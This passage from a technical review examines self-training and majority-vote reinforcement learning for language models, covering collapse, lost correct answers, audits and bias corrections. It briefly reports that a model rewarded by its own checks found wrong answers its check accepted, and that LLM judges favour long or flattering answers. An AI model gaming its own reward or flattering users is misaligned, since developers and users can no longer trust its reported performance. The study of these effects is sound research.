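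The model learned little when He et al. trained it on 25 problems, one at a time, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. It corrected a wrong answer in two cases and made a right answer wrong in one.

In runs of 600 steps each, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which almost all the initial majority answers were incorrect. The model became certain of those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other sets of problems improved. The researchers suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, and found that training on 512 problems moved its predictions about twice as far as training on 32.

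He et al. conclude that collapse always happens eventually, but one of their comparisons doesn't clearly support this. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B was rewarding almost no correct answers by step 200, while a related model that had already been fine-tuned on worked reasoning kept the accuracy of its rewards above 80% throughout the run. The second model might have collapsed later, but the experiment doesn't show that.

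### How correct answers disappear

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses answers it used to get right. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained on majority votes over 64 attempts. Across two of the four mathematics benchmarks, the models got worse at 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. They could already solve another 44.5% and still could after training.

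The losses depended heavily on the model. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Llama's average accuracy rose because the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. It got worse on 53.8% of problems, but its average is too high for it to have failed every attempt at them, since its accuracy would then have been at most 46.2%. Many of these problems must therefore have become harder without becoming impossible, unless the average and the 53.8% figure come from different points in training.

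For the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. These figures exaggerate the typical decline because Lin, Kuai and colleagues selected the problems for that outcome. But they show that the correct answer can lose an early lead, which conflicts with the assumption of a stable majority in the theorem of He and colleagues.

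The flip rate, the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next, is a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. It rose early in training and then dropped as the votes settled, before test accuracy visibly fell. In Llama's runs on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had dropped.

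Lin, Kuai and colleagues used this signal to reduce the reward for unstable answers, give a small reward to common minority answers, and skip some updates on problems where a contested answer had become dominant. Compared with ordinary majority-vote training, average accuracy over the four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama and by 2 to 3 points for the other two models, so at least part of the loss was avoidable without labels.

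### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

If every problem developed separately, adding more problems wouldn't cause collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect by the parameters that problems share. The starting point is the three-vote calculation, in which *p* changes by

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

In a simple form of reinforcement learning with three attempts, the same expression gives the average push on an answer's logit. Ding then writes the logit of problem *i* as

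zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all problems, and λ is the strength of the sharing. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, but v gets a push from every problem. A chance imbalance in v grows as long as the problems are undecided, which here means that *p* lies between 0.21 and 0.79. More problems take longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. It takes over when N exceeds roughly

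N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G is larger for less confident models.

Ding simulated problems whose initial majority answer was right 80% of the time. With λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the critical number was about 536. Accuracy stayed near 80% below that number, but well above it the model gave every problem the same answer, so agreement reached 99.9% while accuracy fell to 50%. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60. Models that started above 79% confidence on every problem never collapsed.

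An experiment with a small neural network supports the mechanism. The network had to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. Ding built a version in which a shared push cancels out, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared push back, the collapse returned, and it happened almost every time once the push was strong.

The theory is much less reliable at predicting which networks will collapse. Predictions from the untrained state were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network with a predicted risk of practically zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. When Ding rewarded a balanced mix of answers, the network no longer gave the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern took over. Ding didn't test any pretrained language model.

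If the mechanism carries over, a strict confidence filter that keeps only questions with more than 79% agreement would help by leaving out the undecided ones that amplify a shared push. Ding suggests training on confident problems first, but hasn't tested it. The filter would still keep confident errors, and each round would make the model more certain of them.

### Repeated training on ordinary text

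Most of these experiments use small models or problems with a single short answer. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested open-ended text with OLMo-2, a family of open language models. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. Some versions wrote each text without a prompt, and others continued the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from the original training data.

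The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. The decline was slow, and the larger model lost at least as much as the smaller one. Training on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, so the training settings alone don't explain the losses.

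Nakamura and colleagues also tried a confidence filter, but only for one round and only on the smaller model. They generated three times as much text as they needed and split it into groups by perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability.

| Text used for training | Average score | Perplexity on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| Unfiltered | 59.5 | 11.34 |
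| Most predictable third | 59.8 | 11.43 |
| Middle third | 59.9 | 11.37 |
| Least predictable third | 59.5 | 11.40 |

Choosing the most predictable text recovered most of the small loss in the benchmark score but made the model slightly worse at predicting its original training data. No version beat the original model. The differences are small, and one round isn't enough to tell whether the filter would slow a decline over many rounds.

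Lower text quality seems to explain the results better than loss of variety does. Nakamura and colleagues measured how similar the generated texts were to one another and found no consistent link with benchmark scores. But when GPT-4o compared the smaller model's unprompted texts with the original training data, it chose the original in 86% of cases after one round and 98% after three.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains come from information that people build into the pipeline. That conclusion fits their experiment, in which the model wrote freely and nothing checked its output. But it is too strong for questions with one correct answer, where a vote across several attempts can extract knowledge that a single attempt often misses.

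### When confident agreement is a useful signal

Voting helps when a model's most common answer is right much more often than a single attempt. If training on one question doesn't affect answers to others, this gap in accuracy is the most that repeated rounds can add. In the PaLM experiment, one round of training brought single attempts on GSM8K almost level with the original vote, so further rounds of the same voting could have added only about one point. After that, they could only have made the model more certain. Similarly, in the five rounds run by Sumit and colleagues, confidence rose while accuracy stayed nearly flat.

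Developers can measure this difference on a modest number of labelled questions before each round. The agreement rate can't replace this measurement, because it approached 100% both in the stable run by He and colleagues on 32 problems and in the simulations that ended at chance accuracy.

Filtering by agreement is most likely to entrench errors when a weak model trains on hard problems, as Llama did, because its attempts often share the same mistake. It is also risky when the model trains for a long time on many undecided questions. A few rounds on questions the model mostly gets right are much safer, though the model has less to learn from them.

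A model's judgment can remain useful for longer if checking an answer is easier than finding it. He and colleagues trained two small models on a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded each solution that the model itself judged correct. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model found answers that its own check wrongly accepted, but then recovered to above 50%. Both models ended up solving more puzzles than they did when trained with an entropy reward. The check worked because it tested the arithmetic in each solution, whereas a vote only counts how often the same answer appears.

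## Ways to reduce or correct the bias

Most remedies depend on records that a simple filter throws away. Developers should save every discarded question with the model's answer, its confidence score and the threshold at the time. They can then measure what the filter removed.

### Auditing the discarded cases

In the pool of 1,000 questions, a threshold of 0.9 discards 500 answers, of which 200 are right. Suppose experts check a random 50 of the 500. On average they will find 20 right answers, or 40%, with a standard error of

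√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. If the kept answers are 95% right, the estimate for the whole pool is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%. Its standard error is only about 3.5 points because the discarded cases make up half the pool.

If the experts use the saved scores to check 30 middling answers and 20 hard ones as separate groups, the standard error of the accuracy estimate for the discarded cases falls to 6 percentage points. The audit also shows that accuracy is about 60% for the middling answers and 10% for the hard ones, so the two groups may need different treatment.

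Developers can also check some kinds of answer more often than others. The method in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) checks each answer with a known probability π(x), which is higher where the model is less certain, and puts the results into a doubly robust estimator. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give its variance. In the notation of the earlier accuracy formula, it is

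(1/N) × (Var(v) + E[(v − m(x))² × (1/π(x) − 1)])

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m(x) is the predicted chance of a right answer. The first term drops out if the aim is to estimate accuracy only for this pool. The second becomes large if π(x) is small where the predictions are poor, as with confident errors.

The table applies the formula to about 100 checks on the pool of 1,000, with the model's confidence as the prediction.

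| Rule for choosing answers to check | Easy | Middling | Hard | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 10% | 10% | 10% | 3.7 points |
| In proportion to 1 − confidence | 1.6% | 13.2% | 26.3% | 4.6 points |
| Average of the two rates | 5.8% | 11.6% | 18.2% | 3.5 points |

Sampling by the model's confidence is worse than ignoring it here. Each checked easy answer has a weight of about 63, so finding one of the 25 confident errors moves the estimate by 6 points. Li and colleagues saw the same problem in survey data when they trained the predictive model on a small dataset. They mix the two sampling rules and prove that, with enough data and an accurate estimate of the best mix, the result is at least as precise as either rule alone.

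An audit measures the bias but doesn't change the training data. Developers can use the results to recalibrate the confidence scores after each round, choose questions that need extra attempts, or relabel wrong answers as "I don't know".

### Keeping a random fraction of low scores

A pipeline can restore positivity in the training set by keeping each low-scoring case with a known, nonzero probability. It can then apply inverse-probability weighting, which weights each kept case by the inverse of its probability of being kept. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces this method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

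Weighting increases variance. A common measure of the loss of precision is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. It gives the number of equally weighted cases that would produce an estimate about as precise.

| Share of low scores kept | Cases in training set | Weight of each low score | Equivalent equally weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 505 | 100 | 20 |
| 10% | 550 | 10 | 182 |
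| 20% | 600 | 5 | 333 |
| 50% | 750 | 2 | 667 |

Weighting also brings back the wrong labels. At a retention rate of 10%, the pipeline keeps about 50 low-scoring cases, of which 30 have wrong pseudo-labels. With a weight of 10, those 30 count as 300 errors. The easy group adds 25, for a total of 325 out of 1,000, the same error rate as without a filter. Random retention with pseudo-labels is therefore a noisier version of training on everything. It becomes useful when experts correct the 50 retained labels, which reduces the weighted error rate to 2.5%. The audit sample can also serve this purpose.

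Weighting may not work as intended in large neural networks, because a network that can fit every training example can bring each loss close to zero however the examples are weighted. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected such networks early in training but had less effect with each pass through the data. Some forms of regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its data, restored part of the effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews later work in which changing the loss function helped where weights did not. Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes, so weights may keep more of their effect.

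### Correcting false labels with a checked sample

A small set of correct labels can also correct the pseudo-labels on questions that nobody checked. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, use a training loss with three parts:

loss = (pseudo-label loss on all cases) − (pseudo-label loss on checked cases) + (correct-label loss on checked cases)

Each part is an average. The last two estimate how much the pseudo-labels distort the loss, and adding them removes that distortion on average.

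In the easy group, for example, training on hard pseudo-labels favors a confidence of 0.999 over the correct 0.95. A large random sample of checked answers would show that the pseudo-label loss is too low by 0.148 at 0.95 and by 0.345 at 0.999. Adding these amounts gives 0.95 the lower loss.

The checked cases must be a random sample of the pool or be weighted to correct for uneven sampling. Even then, the method can be unstable, and Zhu and colleagues had to introduce the correction gradually during training. One likely reason is that the method subtracts the loss on the checked cases' pseudo-labels, so a flexible model can lower its total loss without limit by making the wrong pseudo-labels among them ever less probable.

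The correction's effect depended on the amount of data. On photographs in 100 classes, with correct labels for 20% of them, the correction raised one network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points compared with an ordinary mix of correct labels and pseudo-labels. On a smaller version of the dataset, with 100 photographs per class, it made almost no difference when each class had one correct label (2.75% accuracy compared with 2.73%). When each class had 20 correct labels, it reduced accuracy slightly (13.5% compared with 13.9%).

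*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same correction to image generators that learn from machine-made preference labels. The corrected loss is unbiased no matter how poor those labels are, but it can still be imprecise.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out when a partial correction is better. They study gradients, the directions in which training changes a model. Let B be the size of the bias that pseudo-labels add to the gradient, n the number of human labels in a training step, and S the part of the variance per human label that the pseudo-labels can't predict. Every unbiased method in the family they analyze has a variance of at least S/n, even with unlimited pseudo-labels. The best strength for the correction is approximately

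a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where 1 removes all the bias and 0 accepts it. With B² = 0.01 and S = 1, the best strength is 0.09 for 10 human labels, 0.5 for 100 and 0.91 for 1,000. At 100 labels, the half-strength correction has an expected squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.01 for the unbiased method.

The method estimates the best strength during training. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods for language models of up to 3 billion parameters with few human labels. But the formula minimizes the error of a single step, and any bias it leaves can persist throughout training.

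### Soft labels and graded weights

When no correct labels are available for the low-scoring cases, developers can at least reduce their influence instead of deleting them. One way is to use soft labels. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a calibrated score gives the model's answer a probability c. If the soft label uses c as the target, the loss for a new confidence p is

−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p)

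which is lowest at p = c, so training moves the model's confidence towards the calibrated value. This requires some labelled data for calibration, and it can't show which answers are wrong. For longer answers, the closest equivalent is to train on all the sampled answers in their original proportions. That preserves the model's uncertainty but, by the zero-gradient argument, teaches it nothing on average.

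Graded weights keep the hard label but count it less. The SoftMatch method of Chen and colleagues gives full weight to cases whose confidence c is at or above the recent average μ. Below the average, the weight is

exp(−(c − μ)² / (2σ²))

where σ is the standard deviation of recent confidence scores. In the pool of 1,000, μ is 0.81 and σ is about 0.18, so the easy, middling and hard groups get weights of 1, 0.95 and 0.23. Wrong answers then make up about 22% of the total weight, compared with 5% under the strict filter and 32.5% with no filter. The method keeps all three groups but lets in many more errors than the filter.

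Uncertainty-aware selection, which accepts a pseudo-label only if repeated predictions vary little, can remove some unstable errors, but consistent mistakes still pass the filter. Weighting pseudo-labels instead of accepting or rejecting them has a similar weakness. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) points out that a single model can give high weights to its own wrong labels, especially early in training.

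A recent method looks for other evidence of reliability inside the model. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SpeCal*, start with reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching the majority of eight attempts. They then adjust how much each question and each attempt counts, using hidden states, the model's internal activations while it writes. A question counts more if the hidden states of its attempts differ substantially along a moderate number of directions. For a single attempt, the score is

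s = ‖Px‖² / ‖x‖²

where x is the difference between its hidden state and the average of the other seven, and P keeps only the part of x that lies along the main directions in which those seven vary. An attempt that differs from the rest in an unusual way scores low and counts less.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | SpeCal | Rewards from correct answers |
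|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.5% | 42.7% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.7% | 47.9% | 50.3% | 51.1% |

SpeCal closed most of the gap between majority voting and training with correct answers. Its default settings beat every alternative tested on Qwen3-8B-Base, so they may be partly tuned to these benchmarks. But even the worst alternative reached 44.1%, which is better than majority voting.

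SpeCal doesn't correct a wrong reward. Its weights are positive, so if six of eight attempts share a wrong answer, training still favors that answer, though perhaps less strongly. Tang and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration or abstention. They also trained for only 500 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run didn't collapse until about 1,000, so the results don't show whether SpeCal prevents late collapse.

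### External checks and separate judges

An external check can catch errors that the model scores with high confidence. For example, a program can run code against tests, or check a proposed integral by comparing numerical values at several points. He and colleagues argue that such checks remain reliable as the model improves, because they don't depend on its confidence.

That argument applies only to what the check measures. A program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong. Training on checkable answers also shifts the data towards mathematics and code, and hard questions with no successful attempt still drop out. Making more attempts at hard questions helps keep them in the data, but it doesn't help with the other two problems.

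When answers can't be checked mechanically, developers can use a second model as a judge. Even a fairly accurate judge lets through many wrong answers to hard questions, because most of the answers to those questions are wrong. This would happen, for example, with a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in every group of the pool.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
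|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 428 | 5 | 1% |
| Middling | 162 | 24 | 13% |
| Hard | 18 | 36 | 67% |

The overall error rate is about 10%, but two-thirds of the accepted answers to hard questions are wrong. Real judges also make systematic mistakes. Frankel and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges tend to favor long answers and answers that flatter the user. If the judge and the model share training data, they may also make the same factual errors. Over many rounds of filtering, the model can take on the judge's biases.

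A verifier trained on a few correct labels may reintroduce selection bias. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) describes a small verifier that classifies reasoning as right or wrong. Its pipeline keeps only the examples on which the verifier is confident, so the selection depends on the verifier's confidence instead of the model's.

How well a model checks its own work can depend on the prompt. In the number puzzle experiments by He and colleagues, a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% accuracy to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version improved with only one of them. Developers should therefore audit a model that judges answers as they would a confidence filter, by examining random samples of both the answers it accepts and those it rejects.

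### Kurbucz's test for regressions

Researchers sometimes analyze pseudo-labelled data instead of training a model on it. Kurbucz provides a test of whether a threshold is safe for the earlier problem of comparing two groups when most people's group is unknown. Let p be a calibrated probability of belonging to the first group, and X the control variables, such as age.

The test uses two numbers. The residual score variance, V* = E[Var(p | X)], measures how much information the score adds to the controls, and it must be above 0 for the method to work. The attenuation factor κ is the share of the true difference that remains after a threshold turns the probabilities into hard labels:

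κ = E[h × r] / E[h²]

Here r is p minus its average for people with the same controls, and h is the same quantity for the hard label. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and no controls, r is ±0.3 and h is ±0.5, so κ is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

The decision rule has three outcomes:

- If the estimate from probabilities has a larger standard error than an estimate from the truly labelled cases alone, use only the labelled cases.
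- Otherwise, if κ is far from 1 at every threshold under consideration, use the probabilities.
- If κ is close to 1 at some threshold, either approach is acceptable, but Kurbucz still prefers the probabilities because they don't require a threshold.

The rule doesn't define "far from 1" numerically. In one simulation with 3,000 unlabelled cases and a true difference of 1, a threshold of 0.5 gave an average estimate of 0.251, close to the predicted 0.248. Using the probabilities instead gave an average of 1.001.

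A related formula for discarding uncertain cases worked less well. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, it predicted that the estimate would be too low by 0.475, but the average error was only about 0.03. In the simulation, a stricter threshold of 0.95 left only 57 cases on average and gave a mean squared error of 21.9, compared with 0.048 for the estimate from probabilities.

Using probabilities isn't always best. On census data about income and education, κ was about 0.92, so hard labels lost little. When 2,000 people had true labels, using only their data gave a mean squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for hard labels and 1.47 for probabilities. The test applies only to regression estimates from a single round of pseudo-labelling, so developers can't use it to predict whether a threshold will make a language model more accurate or better calibrated.

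### When filtering is still worthwhile

Filtering cuts the share of false labels from 32.5% to 5% in the pool of 1,000. In the mathematics experiment with Qwen3-4B, requiring seven matching answers out of eight would cut it from about a fifth to 7%. *SemiScope* (2026), on classifiers for computer security, adds that false labels can multiply when a pipeline creates artificial examples around them. Its method tunes the threshold between 0.5, which keeps everything in a two-class problem, and 0.99.

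Results differ on how much filtering helps. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) reports that a threshold of 0.94 worked best and that results declined slightly as less confident labels were added. However, the best version added only 192 pseudo-labelled posts to 3,467 that people had labelled. *CARPRT* (2026), on matching images to text labels, found small and inconsistent gains. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.30 increased its accuracy on satellite images from 54.9% to 58.3% but reduced it on aircraft from 24.7% to 24.1%.

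*StreamHear* (2026) describes a speech recognition experiment in which filtering by confidence made results worse. A teacher model labelled recordings for a student model. On one set of company earnings calls, the student's word error rate was 6.92% when it trained on the most confident quarter of the labels and 6.63% when it trained on all of them. The smaller training set may explain much of that difference. The student was also learning from a different model, so even uncertain labels could contain information it lacked, whereas a model that filters its own labels already has the information that produced them.

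A simple comparison shows why this matters. Let q be the accuracy of the discarded pseudo-labels, and r the accuracy the new model would reach on those questions without training on them. Let d be the accuracy it would lose on the kept questions if the extra false labels were included. If both groups of questions are the same size and the model reproduces the labels it trains on, filtering gives higher overall accuracy when

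r + d > q

In the pool, q is 40%. A self-filtering model already gets 40% of these questions right before training, so r stays at 40% if training on the easy questions does no damage. The filter is then better for any positive d. If training on the easy questions reduces r to 30% and d is 5 points, keeping everything is better. This comparison measures only accuracy, so the more accurate model could still be overconfident or fail to abstain.

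Filtering has the clearest advantage when an audit shows that most discarded answers are wrong, nobody has the resources to correct them, and the deployed system will pass similar questions to a person. If people handle every question outside the easy group, the model loses little by not training on the other 500 answers, and it avoids 300 false labels. The case for filtering is much weaker when the model must answer every question and many of the discarded answers are right.
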